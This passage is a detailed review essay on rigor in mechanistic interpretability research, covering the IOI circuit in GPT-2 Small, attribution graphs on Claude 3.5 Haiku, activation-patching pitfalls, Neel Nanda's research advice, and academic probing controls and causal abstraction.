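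Next they looked for the attention heads responsible, starting at the output and working backwards. Ordinary activation patching was not precise enough for this, because a patched head can affect the output both directly and through other heads. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching, which isolates the direct route from one head (the sender) to a chosen receiver:

1. Run the model on an IOI sentence, and on a version of it with three unrelated names, so that no name repeats. Save the activations from both runs.
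2. Run the IOI sentence again with the sender's activation taken from the three-name run. Hold every other head at its original value, and record what the receiver would now compute.
3. Run the IOI sentence once more, changing only the receiver to the recorded value. Let everything after it respond, and measure how far the logit difference moves.

When the receiver was the final residual stream, only a few heads had a large effect. Three of them, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (the layer, then the head), raised the logit difference. On average these heads placed 0.59 of their attention on the correct name, so the researchers hypothesised that the heads copy whichever name they attend to. To test this, the researchers calculated what each head would output if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the head's top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for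 an average head. The researchers called the three heads name movers.

Wang and colleagues next asked why the name movers attend to "Mary" rather than "John". They made the name movers' queries the receiver and found four heads that influence them. Patching these four heads shifted the name movers' attention towards the first "John", so the heads normally keep attention away from it. The researchers then repeated the procedure one stage further back and found the heads that detect the repetition of "John".

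The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. In the example sentence, "When Mary and John went to the store ...", they do the following:

| Class | Heads | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2 | Record, just after the first "John", that the preceding token was "John" |
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and signal the repetition |
| Induction heads | 4 | Produce much the same signal, using the previous token heads' record |
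| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Carry the signal to the end of the sentence and turn the name movers away from "John" (the S stands for subject) |
| Name movers | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Copy "Mary" to the output if the name movers stop working |

Wang and colleagues summarise the mechanism as a three-step algorithm: identify the names, remove any that repeat, and output the one that remains. Their paper gives this algorithm before the experiments, so the work looks more like a hypothesis test than it was. Each step corresponds to a class of heads, which they identified by tracing backwards and then examining the heads they found.

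The researchers discovered the backup name movers unexpectedly, when they disabled all three known name movers to check that they had not missed any. The logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads, most of which had contributed little before, now supplied the answer. The researchers suspected that this redundancy comes from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network, but they did not test this.

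The evidence is weaker for the early part of the circuit than for the name movers. Wang and colleagues say they skipped some checks on the duplicate token and induction heads for lack of time. They also did not explain the MLPs, although disabling all the MLPs after the first layer left the model unable to do the task.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Finding heads that matter does not show that the list is right, so Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for checking it, all based on knocking out parts of the model. To knock out a head, they replaced its activation with its average over sentences that had the same template but three different names. The average keeps general information, such as that the head outputs a name, but removes anything specific to the sentence. They did not average over IOI sentences because those all contain a repeated name, and the average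 would still have passed that information to later heads.

Let *M* be the whole model, *C* the circuit and *F* the average logit difference. *F(C)* is the average logit difference when everything outside the circuit except the MLPs is knocked out, and *C \ K* is the circuit without the set of heads *K*.

- **Faithfulness:** the circuit alone should perform like the model, so *|F(M) − F(C)|* should be small.
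- **Completeness:** the two should stay similar when they lose the same heads. For every set *K* in the circuit, *|F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)|* should be small.
- **Minimality:** every head *v* in the circuit should matter. There should be some set *K* for which removing *v* as well makes a large difference, so that *|F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)|* is high.

Completeness is needed because models can have redundant mechanisms. Suppose a model contains two identical mechanisms, either of which is enough for the task. A circuit with just one of them is perfectly faithful. But if the researcher removes that mechanism from both the circuit and the model, the circuit fails while the model still works.

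The faithfulness gap was 0.46 out of 3.56, so the circuit reached 87% of the model's performance. However, an appendix table seems to put the intact circuit at 2.62, which would be only 74%. In the minimality test, each head changed the result by at least 1% of the model's logit difference for some choice of *K*, which is a low threshold.

The circuit failed the hardest test of completeness. Its 26 heads allow about 67 million possible sets *K*, so the researchers could only test a sample. Random sets and whole classes of heads gave small gaps. A greedy search, which added heads one at a time to make the gap as large as possible, found sets with gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original score. These sets mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers could not say what was missing from the circuit.

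They also tried a simpler circuit that left out the negative and backup name movers and a few others. As the paper describes it, this circuit had 13 heads, half as many as the full circuit, yet its faithfulness gap was only 0.1. Judged by faithfulness alone, the simpler circuit would be the better one. It did worse than the full circuit on completeness with random sets and whole classes, though the two did about equally badly under the greedy search. Faithfulness is the easiest of the three criteria to report, but this comparison is a good reason not to rely on it alone.

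The circuit depends on detecting repetition, so Wang and colleagues also predicted that repeating the correct name would cause the model to make mistakes. After they inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day", GPT-2 Small gave the wrong name the higher probability 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. Inserting the already repeated name instead gave a rate of 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the errors. The result also reveals a gap in the algorithm. When both names are repeated, the algorithm removes both and has nothing left to output, but the model still gave the right name the higher probability about three times out of four. A forum post, *GPT-2′s IOI behavior is defined where the paper's algorithm isn't*, raises the same problem.

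Like IIA, all these scores are averages. Another follow-up, *GPT-2 Sometimes Fails at IOI*, ran GPT-2 on all 9 million sentences that fit one arrangement of the templates and found that the model fails the task for a noticeable fraction of the names, including "Lisa".

Even so, the circuit became a standard example. In *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*, Nanda called it "maybe the third example of a well understood circuit in a real model". The circuit is now too well documented to be a good test of whether an AI agent can discover circuits. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 lists the "canonical" heads from published work and wrongly credits that work to Anthropic.

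### Attribution graphs

Attention heads are large units, and one head can do unrelated things on different inputs. Anthropic's researchers now mostly work with smaller units, which they call features. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, set out a method for drawing a graph of the features behind a single output. In brief, it works as follows:

1. Train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLPs. Like a sparse autoencoder, it works with sparsely active features. The largest one for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, had 30 million features.
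2. Run the model on one prompt. Keep its attention patterns fixed, and add an "error node" wherever the transcoder's output differs from the real MLP output. The combination now matches the model exactly on this prompt.
3. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one. The contribution of feature *s* to feature *t* is *a × w*, where *a* is the activation of *s* and *w* is the strength of the connection between them. Because the attention patterns are fixed, these contributions simply add up.
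4. Remove the features and connections that have little influence on the output. This typically cuts the number of nodes to a tenth, at a cost of about 20% of the explained behaviour.

The remaining graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections, and a person has to interpret it. The researcher reads passages of text that activate a feature, notes which output tokens the feature promotes, and labels it. The researcher then groups features that play similar roles into "supernodes". Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping but found no method that covered all the cases they needed.

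Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph had a path from "Dallas" features to "Texas" features to "Austin", and a more direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin". This suggested that the model works out the state as an intermediate step but also uses a shortcut.

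A graph describes the transcoder's version of the computation, which may differ from the model's own, so the researchers tested the graph by intervening in the model. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. They then suppressed "Texas" and activated the "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". This last test resembles an interchange intervention, except that the researchers chose the features by hand and could adjust how strongly to activate them.

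In another case, the researchers asked the model to write a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and it ended the second line with "rabbit". The graph showed that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the second line began, although the researchers had assumed that the model would choose the rhyme only at the end of that line. Changing these features at the line break changed the final word, but making the same change at other positions had no effect. The researchers found such planning features in about half the poems they examined.

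### How far the checks go

Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and groups before they measured the effects of interventions, which guards against adjusting the story to fit the results. But their technique holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so effects on features before that layer must match the graph even if the graph is wrong. They therefore treat changes in the model's output as the most important evidence. They also usually tried several layers and reported the one with the largest effect, which makes a positive result easier to get.

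In broader tests, Ameisen and colleagues found that the influence of one feature on another in the graph correlated at 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first feature from the model. Predictions were reasonably good a few layers after an intervention and much worse many layers later. They describe the validation in their case studies as "very coarse", which seems fair because the interventions support the main steps of a graph but not its details.

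Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published come from the successes, and even those explain only a small part of what the model does. "Satisfying" is their own judgement, so another team might get a different fraction.

Some of the failures have known causes. On a disguised request for malware, almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, which nobody can interpret. A more general problem is that the method takes attention patterns as given. For the "Aunt Sally" example, the graph shows that the model predicted "Sally" because the name appeared earlier, but not why it attended to that name. The newer method therefore can't replace the older one, since it would miss the central step of the IOI circuit, in which the S-inhibition heads change where the name movers attend.

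*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (May 2025) announced Anthropic's release of software for making attribution graphs for models with public weights. Anthropic's team continues to work with features, and its *Circuits Updates* (2026) include an early report that a feature's connections to later parts of the network predict whether changing the feature will steer the model's behaviour. Anthropic asks readers to treat these updates like remarks at a lab meeting rather than finished papers.

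### What exploration adds, and what it leaves to judgement

The S-inhibition heads show how exploration can correct a plausible hypothesis that a test might have confirmed. A researcher might propose that these heads carry the repeated name. The obvious test is to patch them from a sentence in which "Mary" is the repeated name. When Wang and colleagues did this, the average logit difference went from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model now gave "John" a higher logit than "Mary" on average, as the hypothesis predicts.

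But they had noticed that the attention of the heads feeding this part of the circuit depends on the position of the first "John", so they also tried sentences that swap the first two names and keep "John" as the repeated one. The hypothesis predicts no change, but the logit difference fell to −0.99, so the model again preferred the wrong name. When they changed the names and kept the positions, it fell only to 2.45. The heads mostly carry the position of the repeated name, and to a lesser extent the name itself. Causal abstraction could have tested this from the start, but only if someone had thought to treat position as a variable.

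A test of a chosen algorithm can also pass without revealing components that are not part of the algorithm. For example, the rule "output the name that does not repeat" predicts the right answer whether or not the model has backup or negative name movers, but someone who wants to disable the behaviour would need to know about the backups.

Attribution graphs include only active features, so they can omit suppressed features that help explain an output. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, has features for declining to answer, which other features suppress when the model recognises a name. To explain why the model answered, a researcher has to suspect that the missing features matter and add them to the graph by hand. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that this loses some of the benefit of "exploratory, hypothesis-free analysis".

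The researcher also has to decide where a circuit ends. Wang and colleagues say they chose the eight backup name movers arbitrarily, by keeping the heads that had an effect above 2% and belonged to no other class. An earlier workshop version of *Interpretability in the Wild* counted 28 heads in the circuit instead of 26.

Labels are the hardest choice to check. Arithmetic is an exception, because Ameisen and colleagues could compare each feature's label with its activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They found numerous mistakes in the labels they had based on text examples alone. For instance, they had thought one feature was for any sum that ends in 5, but it was for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. They expect labels to be even less reliable for something like refusal, where a model may have dozens of similar features and nobody can list all the relevant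 inputs.

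## What do the circuits community's guides say about rigor?

Circuits researchers leave a good deal to judgement, so their advice to newcomers about checking it matters. The best-known advice is by Neel Nanda, who had supervised more than 20 papers by April 2025. His *How I Think About My Research Process* (2025) divides a project into choosing a problem, exploring, testing hypotheses and writing up. He asks for very little proof during exploration and a great deal during testing.

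### Exploring without a hypothesis

Nanda argues that researchers often start without knowing the right question. They might begin with "What does chat fine-tuning change in a language model?", which no single experiment could answer. After exploring for a while, they may reach a question they can test, such as whether chat models store a summary of the user's prompt at the token that ends the user's turn. Researchers often spend most of their effort discovering what kind of question is worth asking, in this case where the model stores information. Turning that question into a precise hypothesis is then often easy.

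In *My Research Process* (2025), Nanda also says that the usual picture of hypothesis testing can mislead, because it assumes that researchers can list all the serious hypotheses. He thinks they usually can't, and that they should give most of the probability to "something I haven't thought of yet". If he is right, researchers who carefully compare two hypotheses will often be comparing two wrong ones.

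He therefore tells researchers to choose early experiments by how much they will learn per unit of time. A crude experiment that takes an hour is usually a better first step than a conclusive one that takes weeks. Studying a single prompt in depth is fine, and so is believing something false for a while, as long as varied new information keeps coming in to expose the mistake. He warns against too much scepticism at this stage, because researchers have to follow up an unproven idea before they can design a good test of it. In September 2025 he suggested, as rough guides for newcomers, making a new plot every few minutes if the experiments are fast and changing approach after two hours without learning anything.

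Nanda's work on modular addition shows why this can be useful. Modular addition is the arithmetic of a clock face, where nine plus five is two. In The Inside View's *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*, an earlier podcast interview, he explains that a model trained on this task represents the numbers as angles and adds them by combining rotations. Because angles repeat after a full turn, the sum wraps around automatically. He had not expected to find trigonometry there, and probably few people would have proposed it as their first guess.

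In the same interview he says his biggest insights seem to have come from undirected exploration. This is one successful researcher's recollection, and it gives little evidence of how often exploration leads nowhere. He also says people underestimate how much hypotheses can guide this work. He recommends starting with two or more guesses, even if all of them are probably wrong, because someone with no expectations can't notice a surprise.

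### What Nanda asks for later

Nanda also cares about rigor. In *My Research Process*, he gives a personal estimate that at least half of papers are basically useless because the researchers were not sceptical enough. He often dismisses a paper because he can see a simple, boring explanation for the results that nobody tested.

Nanda's standards change once a researcher can write down a hypothesis and has some idea of what evidence would count against it. They should then look for alternative explanations, compare the results with strong baselines and check for bugs. Nanda also wants researchers to ask whether an observation was more likely under one hypothesis than under another, because a rival to their favourite hypothesis may have predicted it too.

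*How I Think About My Research Process* describes the ideal experiment as one that distinguishes between several plausible hypotheses and confirms a non-obvious prediction. Wang and colleagues' name-swapping test of the S-inhibition heads comes close to this ideal, because it distinguished the hypothesis that the heads carry the repeated name from the hypothesis that they carry its position.

The guides particularly emphasize baselines. In the interview, Nanda complains that people report a number and call it big without checking what they would get from shuffled or randomly rotated data. In his 2025 advice to newcomers, he says the baseline should be something people would actually use, and that researchers should put as much effort into tuning it as their own method. For example, a steering vector (a direction that researchers add to the activations to change a model's behaviour) should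 do better than a change to the system prompt. He also cites RMU, a method for making models unlearn information. Its developers said it relied on a meaningful direction, but later work found that a random vector did just as well, because the method worked by adding a vector so large that it broke the model.

Nanda also says that case studies are no longer enough at this stage. He wants quantitative evidence, and he wants researchers to pick any individual cases at random, because they can easily pick flattering ones without meaning to. He makes an exception for claims that at least one example of something exists.

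The standard of evidence rises again when researchers write up their work, because readers will be more sceptical than the researchers and have not seen all the small pieces of evidence that built up during the project. Nanda asks for sanity checks, statistical robustness and a frank account of limitations, and he encourages people to publish negative results. He also tells newcomers to treat their own excitement as a warning. He argues that an exciting result is more likely than usual to be wrong, because most true results are not exciting but a fair number of false ones are.

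### The defence of qualitative evidence

Nanda treats a striking case study mainly as a starting point. Olah and Jermyn give such evidence a larger role in *Reflections on Qualitative Research* (2024). They argue that interpretability is too young to rely mainly on numbers and that researchers should keep returning to direct observation, as Hooke did when he drew cells. People could count white blood cells only after someone had noticed cells.

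They worry mainly about summary statistics, which can hide large differences between datasets. A standard example is Anscombe's quartet, four very different datasets with nearly the same mean, standard deviation and correlation. In a mature field, researchers know what their measures mean and where they fail. In interpretability, Olah and Jermyn say, people sometimes invent a metric, assert that it tracks some property, and then measure it with great care. The error bars show how precisely they measured the metric, but not whether it tracks the property.

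In an example from their own team's work, the researchers tried tanh regularization, a change to how they trained the networks that break activations into features. The summary statistics looked promising, and the researchers realised they were misleading only after inspecting the features themselves.

Olah and Jermyn share Nanda's view that nobody can yet list the right hypotheses. They compare this to a physicist in the 1800s trying to explain how the Sun produces energy. Any list of candidates would have left out nuclear physics, and testing those candidates carefully could not have fixed the omission. A single number can help researchers choose between two known theories, but it is little help in deciding which theories to consider.

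To tell a real qualitative finding from an imagined one, Olah and Jermyn propose looking for the *signal of structure*, a pattern so detailed that it can't be noise or an artefact of the measurement and must come from the object under study. Examples include Hooke's cells and the weights between curve detectors in InceptionV1. They argue that cherry-picking doesn't invalidate such a finding, because Hooke's drawing would show something real even if he had looked at hundreds of dull specimens and never mentioned them.

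The essay says researchers have to rule out every other source of a pattern before treating it as evidence about the network. Some saliency maps, for example, look highly structured, but much of the structure comes from the input image, so the maps may reveal little about the network. The essay also acknowledges that it is "exceedingly easy to fool oneself with qualitative research".

I find the argument convincing for the claim that a pattern exists, which is also the only case where Nanda lets researchers choose their examples. I find it much less convincing for claims about what the pattern means. Olah and Jermyn themselves say that people could argue over how to interpret the curve-detector weights. Ameisen and colleagues at first mislabelled many of their arithmetic features, even though the features had plenty of structure. Most claims about circuits are of this second kind. They describe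 what a component does, usually over a whole range of inputs, and a few chosen examples can't support that, however striking they are.

### Restoring and corrupting activations

Heimersheim and Nanda's advice on activation patching, the most technical of the guides, distinguishes exploratory from confirmatory patching. Researchers explore by patching one component at a time to see which ones matter. To confirm a circuit, they patch many at once, for example by corrupting everything outside the proposed circuit and checking that the behaviour survives.

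A researcher exploring how a model works should change as little of the prompt as possible, because a narrow change shows what information each component carries. In the IOI sentence, changing the second "John" to "Mary" traces information about which name repeats, while changing it to "Alice" traces information about whether any name repeats. To confirm a circuit, a researcher needs a wide range of prompts that varies everything the hypothesis mentions.

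Researchers also have to choose a direction. Call a prompt *clean* if the model shows the behaviour on it and *corrupted* if it does not:

- Restoring (or "denoising") means copying a clean activation into the corrupted run. If the behaviour returns, the activation was sufficient to bring it back.
- Corrupting (or "noising") means copying a corrupted activation into the clean run. If the behaviour breaks, the activation was necessary to maintain it.

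It is tempting to treat these as two versions of one test, but they can give opposite answers. Suppose that components A and B feed into C, and C determines the output. All three equal 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Patching A alone gives these values for C:

| Circuit | Restoring A | Corrupting A |
|---|---|---|
| C = A AND B | 1 AND 0 = 0, no effect | 0 AND 1 = 0, behaviour breaks |
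| C = A OR B | 1 OR 0 = 1, behaviour returns | 0 OR 1 = 1, no effect |

Patching B alone gives the same results. A researcher who only restores activations will find C but miss both A and B in the AND circuit, and one who only corrupts activations will do the same in the OR circuit. Nobody knows beforehand which kind of circuit a model contains, so the safe course is to patch in both directions.

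Even a correct result can mislead. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of an imagined model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together and raises the logit for "Prize". The corrupted prompts consist of random words.

Corrupting the head, the neuron or either word's embedding (the numbers that the model first assigns to the word) breaks the behaviour. Restoring the neuron alone brings the behaviour back, but restoring the head alone does not. The restored neuron carries a value that the model computed on the clean prompt, with the head and both words intact, so the patch includes their contributions. A careless researcher could miss this and conclude that the neuron produces the behaviour on its own. A successful restoration finds a cross-section of the circuit,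 and other necessary parts may lie upstream.

Backup components behave like an OR circuit. If one head fails and another takes over, corrupting the first will make it look less important than it is. Heimersheim and Nanda think the effect of corrupting it is usually still visible, because backups tend to replace only part of what was lost (about 70% in work by McGrath and colleagues). That seems too reassuring, since the backups in the IOI circuit replaced almost all of what the name movers contributed.

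Components that work against the right answer cause a different problem, which Heimersheim and Nanda call unsolved. A circuit that leaves out half the helpful components and all the harmful ones can match the whole model's score. This may partly explain why the simpler IOI circuit, without the negative name movers, looked more faithful than the full one.

Other researchers have adopted the distinction between noising and denoising. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models (networks that score a chatbot's answers, often for use in training), offers the two as separate modes and cites Heimersheim's work.

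### Choosing a measure

The choice of measure can change the result too. Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most, partly because the components' contributions to it add up. Adding 2 to a logit, by contrast, may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where the probability started. Accuracy is worse for exploration because it changes only when the right answer crosses a threshold. If several components contribute equally, only the last one, which takes the answer over the threshold, appears to matter.

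The logit difference can also mislead. Suppose that on the corrupted prompt the model gives "Rome" a logit 4 points higher than "Paris", so the difference (Paris minus Rome) is −4. A patch that only damages the model may make the two logits equal, raising the difference to 0. This looks like substantial progress towards "Paris", even though the patch supplied no information about Paris. Looking at each answer separately would reveal the problem. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend calculating several measures, and they treat agreement among them as stronger evidence than any single measure.

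Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, tested such choices on models with up to 6 billion parameters. They found that the choice of measure and the way the prompt was corrupted could change the interpretation. One common method was to add random noise to the prompt's embeddings. With slightly less noise than an influential 2022 study had used, the model could still recover the right answer, which left much less of an effect to trace.

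### Picking the analysis that worked

With two directions, three sets of corrupted prompts and five measures, a single patching experiment already has 30 versions. Someone who makes a plot every five minutes will make 480 in a 40-hour week. Some will look good by luck, and researchers are most likely to follow up and eventually publish those.

If a researcher tries 20 independent analyses, each with a 5% chance of looking positive when there is nothing to find, the chance that at least one looks positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Analyses of the same activations overlap, so the real figure would usually be lower, but nobody can calculate it without knowing what the researcher tried.

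Nanda's advice does contain several protections. Random examples make it harder to show only the best cases. He also asks newcomers to preregister informally, by tracking which results came before they formulated a claim and which came after, and by giving more credit to predictions made in advance. He points them to statistical advice by Paul Bogdan, a psychology and neuroscience researcher who has worked with him on interpretability and has studied which psychology papers replicate.

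In *Statistical suggestions for mech interp research and beyond*, Bogdan prefers small p-values. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as strong as the observed one if there were no real effect. Requiring smaller p-values reduces the risk of false positives when researchers run many analyses. If the threshold for each of the 20 analyses were 0.001 instead of 0.05, the chance of at least one false positive would drop from 64% to about 2%. Bogdan also calculates that when studies have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, about 26% of their significant p-values should fall between 0.01 and 0.05. If a much larger share of a field's significant results falls in that range, its studies are probably too small or its researchers too selective.

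The protections still depend heavily on the researcher's honesty and memory. Informal preregistration leaves no dated public record, so readers can't check which predictions were made before the results. Nanda doesn't ask researchers to set some prompts aside before exploring, as DAS researchers do with pairs of inputs, or to report how many analyses they tried. He does suggest keeping a research log, with a separate document for the most interesting results. Readers could use the log to see how much searching led to a finding, but he recommends it as a working tool, not for publication. Heimersheim and Nanda also suggest recording every patching experiment in one large table with a column for each measure. Publishing that table would solve much of the problem.

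His advice to abandon weak ideas quickly makes the gap worse. He tells researchers to work in sprints of one or two weeks and to move on by default afterwards. That is probably a good use of their time. But few people will write up an idea they dropped after a week, even if negative results are welcome in principle, so the published record will mostly contain ideas that seemed to work.

A count of analyses seems to me the least useful of the missing safeguards, because most of those 480 plots would not test anything in particular. Held-out data would help much more, and interpretability researchers have unusually little excuse for leaving it out. Someone studying the IOI task can generate new sentences with almost no effort, whereas a psychologist who wants new data has to recruit more people. The IOI researcher could explore with half the sentence templates, write down a prediction, and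 then test it once on the other half.

Testing on new prompts would expose a pattern that appeared by luck, but not a wrong interpretation that fits the old and new prompts equally well. To detect a wrong interpretation of that kind, researchers still need what Nanda asks for, which is rival explanations and experiments that distinguish between them. He has since put more weight on checking whether a finding helps with an objective task that the researcher chose beforehand, a further test described in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

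## What does academic interpretability research advise about rigor?

Advice from academic NLP researchers is scattered across methods papers, surveys and university courses, and most of it is about how to test a claim. These researchers seem to have written no equivalent of Nanda's guides, which cover a project from the first idea to the finished paper.

The surveys mainly help researchers choose a method. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, complain of "little unity in the field". They sort methods by the kind of internal unit each treats as the cause of a behaviour, such as a neuron or a direction, so that researchers can pick a method that suits their goal. The courses come closer to telling people how to do research.

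### What students learn

Christopher Potts, a Stanford linguist who co-developed much of causal abstraction, has each team in his natural language understanding course submit a plan before its final paper. Stanford's *Experiment Protocol Overview* (2023) requires the plan to include the core hypotheses, the data, the metrics, the baselines and the reasoning that connects them. Teams don't need any results at that point. Potts says engineers often tell him that they have no hypothesis and only want to see whether a model suits their problem. He replies that this is a hypothesis, and that stating it as a claim will help them choose baselines.

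The plan is looser than a preregistration, because teams may already have results when they write it. But in *Methods and metrics*, Potts also promises never to grade a project on how "good" its results are, which removes one reason to report only the analysis that worked.

Potts's recipe for causal abstraction, in Stanford's *Analysis NLU, Pt 4*, starts with a hypothesis written as a small computer program. He warns that interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) depends heavily on which swaps the researcher runs. Suppose a task has yes-or-no answers and 800 of 1,000 swaps should leave the answer unchanged. Patching a location the network ignores will pass those 800 and fail the other 200, for a score of 0.80. Potts therefore tells students to check how many of their swaps should change the output. A lecture in Stanford's 2026 interpretability course turns this advice into two criteria for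 choosing input pairs. The two inputs should give the variable being tested different values, and the swap should change the output.

David Bau's course at Northeastern University begins more like a circuits project. Each team studies how language models represent a concept from a field outside computer science, such as law or biology. Bau Lab's *Finding a Good Research Question*, an essay for the course, is the closest academic match to Nanda's advice. It tells students to find the smallest open model that shows the behaviour and look inside it for "signs of life", meaning internal structure that seems related to the concept. If a few hours of exploration reveal nothing, the tools or the hypotheses may be wrong, or current methods may not be able to interpret the phenomenon. The essay also advises students to write their question down early but expect to replace it.

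Later in the course, predictions come before results. In an exercise from Northeastern University's *Week 8*, students look for the circuit that recognises puns:

1. They collect what they learned in earlier weeks and write down which layers and token positions they expect to matter.
2. They run an automated method that scores every attention head.
3. They compare the scores with their prediction and note any surprises.
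4. They patch the five highest-scoring heads from a pun into a sentence without one, and measure how much of the effect those heads carry.

The course also warns that a circuit found on one dataset may not hold on another, and that backup components can make an important head look useless. Bau Lab's *Week 0* defines success as a rigorous investigation and adds that carefully validated negative results are publishable.

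Academic teachers differ on whether students should start with a hypothesis. Potts asks for one before the experiments, while Bau lets students explore first and has them write predictions later.

### When the probe does the work

Academic researchers learned to insist on controls largely because of problems with probes. To find out whether a language model represents parts of speech, a researcher might train a probe to predict "noun" or "verb" from the activation at each word. If the probe is right 97% of the time, that suggests the model represents them, but the probe is also trained, so it may have learned to classify the words itself instead of detecting a distinction the model already makes.

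This explains how probes could appear to succeed on random embeddings, a finding that Saphra and Wiegreffe recount. If every word has its own random vector, the vectors contain no grammar. But "cat" has the same vector each time, so a probe trained on that vector with the label "noun" can memorise the pair. Most words have the same part of speech each time they appear, or nearly so, and a probe can therefore label many of them correctly by memorising.

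John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check for this in 2019, the control task:

1. Give each word a random label and keep it wherever the word appears. "Cat" might always get label 37, and "dog" label 15.
2. Train the same kind of probe to predict these labels.
3. Subtract its accuracy on the random labels from its accuracy on the real task. The difference is the probe's *selectivity*.

The language model cannot have learned the random labels, so a probe that predicts them well must have memorised them. Hewitt and Liang compared a linear probe with a small neural network (an MLP) on the first layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model:

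| Probe | Accuracy on parts of speech | Accuracy on random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The MLP probe is slightly more accurate, but its accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. As Hewitt explains in *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, the more easily a probe can memorise, the less its score has to reflect the representation. Probes on ELMo's second layer were slightly less accurate than probes on the first but more selective, so the choice of measure also affected which layer looked better.

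Low selectivity shows that a probe could have memorised its answers, but it doesn't prove that the probe did so. *Probing artificial neural networks* (2021) recommends designing the probe to suit the researcher's goal. A very powerful probe is the right choice for testing whether any function at all could predict a property from the activations, but it becomes misleading when the researcher wants to say how the network itself represents the property.

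Bau made this mistake himself with the Othello model. When linear probes for black and white stones did badly, his team switched to MLP probes, reached 98% accuracy and published. Nanda then found that linear probes work if they are trained to distinguish "my stone or your stone" instead. Bau (2026) now teaches this as an example of "how to do probing wrong". He tells students to look at their raw data for a while before doing anything complicated, because they may find they are asking the wrong question.

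According to *Linear vs Non Linear Probes for Interpretability*, the original team had also done a causal test, in which changing the representation that the MLP probes had found affected the model's behaviour. So the probes and the interventions both supported the claim that the model represented the board, but neither revealed the simpler description.

### Present but unused

A control task can catch a probe that memorises, but a probe may also find information that the network never uses. Bau Lab's *Tutorial* on probes gives the example of a probe that reads the number of vowels in a sentence with 95% accuracy, although the model probably doesn't use that number. The tutorial tells students to start by running probes, which take little compute, at every layer, and then to patch the activations where a probe succeeded. If the patch has no effect, it concludes that the model does not use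 the information for that task. That conclusion is a little too strong, because a backup component can hide the effect of a patch.

*Probes*, a lecture in Stanford's 2026 course, explains why even a good probe can suggest a bad intervention. In its example, a professor fits a classifier to predict which students will pass the final exam from their average grade and the number of assignments they hand in. Students who hand in more work also tend to get better grades, and those who pass are higher on both. But because the two are correlated, the best classifier's direction towards "pass" can combine higher grades with *fewer* assignments. That direction helps predict who will pass, but it would be terrible advice for students. Likewise, the best direction for reading a concept in a network may be a poor one for changing it.

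Yonatan Belinkov's 2022 survey, *Probing Classifiers*, brought these problems together. It distinguishes what a probe can extract from what the network uses, and calls for better baselines and causal tests. Two 2021 studies support this distinction. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), one found that models encode linguistic properties their training task did not require, and the other found that a probe's accuracy on a property does not necessarily track how much the model's behaviour depends on that property.

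Descriptions of single neurons have the same weakness. OpenAI researchers used GPT-4 to write a short description of what activates each neuron in GPT-2 XL. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Jing Huang, Geiger, Potts and colleagues tested such descriptions in two ways. They first checked whether a neuron activated on all the text that fitted its description, and only on that text. They then intervened on the neuron to see whether the concept affected the model's output through it. Even the descriptions with the highest confidence scores had high error rates on the first test, and the neurons had little or no causal effect on the second.

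GPT-2 XL may spread each of these concepts over many neurons, so the weak causal effects do not show that it lacks them. Huang and colleagues question whether neurons are the right level of analysis. But the result counts against the common shortcut of inferring a neuron's function from the text that activates it.

### Claims that an experiment can refute

The 2025 journal version of *Causal Abstraction* sets the strictest standard on the academic side. Geiger and colleagues want interpretability researchers to avoid "just-so" stories, which sound plausible but have no connection to the network's internal workings. They hold claims about networks to "the highest standard of rigorous falsification through experimentation" because researchers can control every activation exactly.

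A researcher has to state both an algorithm and an alignment map. On its own, "the network adds the first two numbers, then the third" is not a testable account of how a network works, because it fits any network that adds correctly. Once the researcher says which activation holds the first sum, the claim predicts the output of every swap at that location, and a single wrong output counts against it.

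This standard is weaker when applied to real networks, for two reasons. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns the alignment map from data, so the researcher specifies only the algorithm beforehand and then searches for a map under which the network matches it. Real networks also rarely match an algorithm perfectly, so the researcher has to choose a score below which to reject the hypothesis. If the researcher chooses that cutoff after seeing the score, very little can refute the claim.

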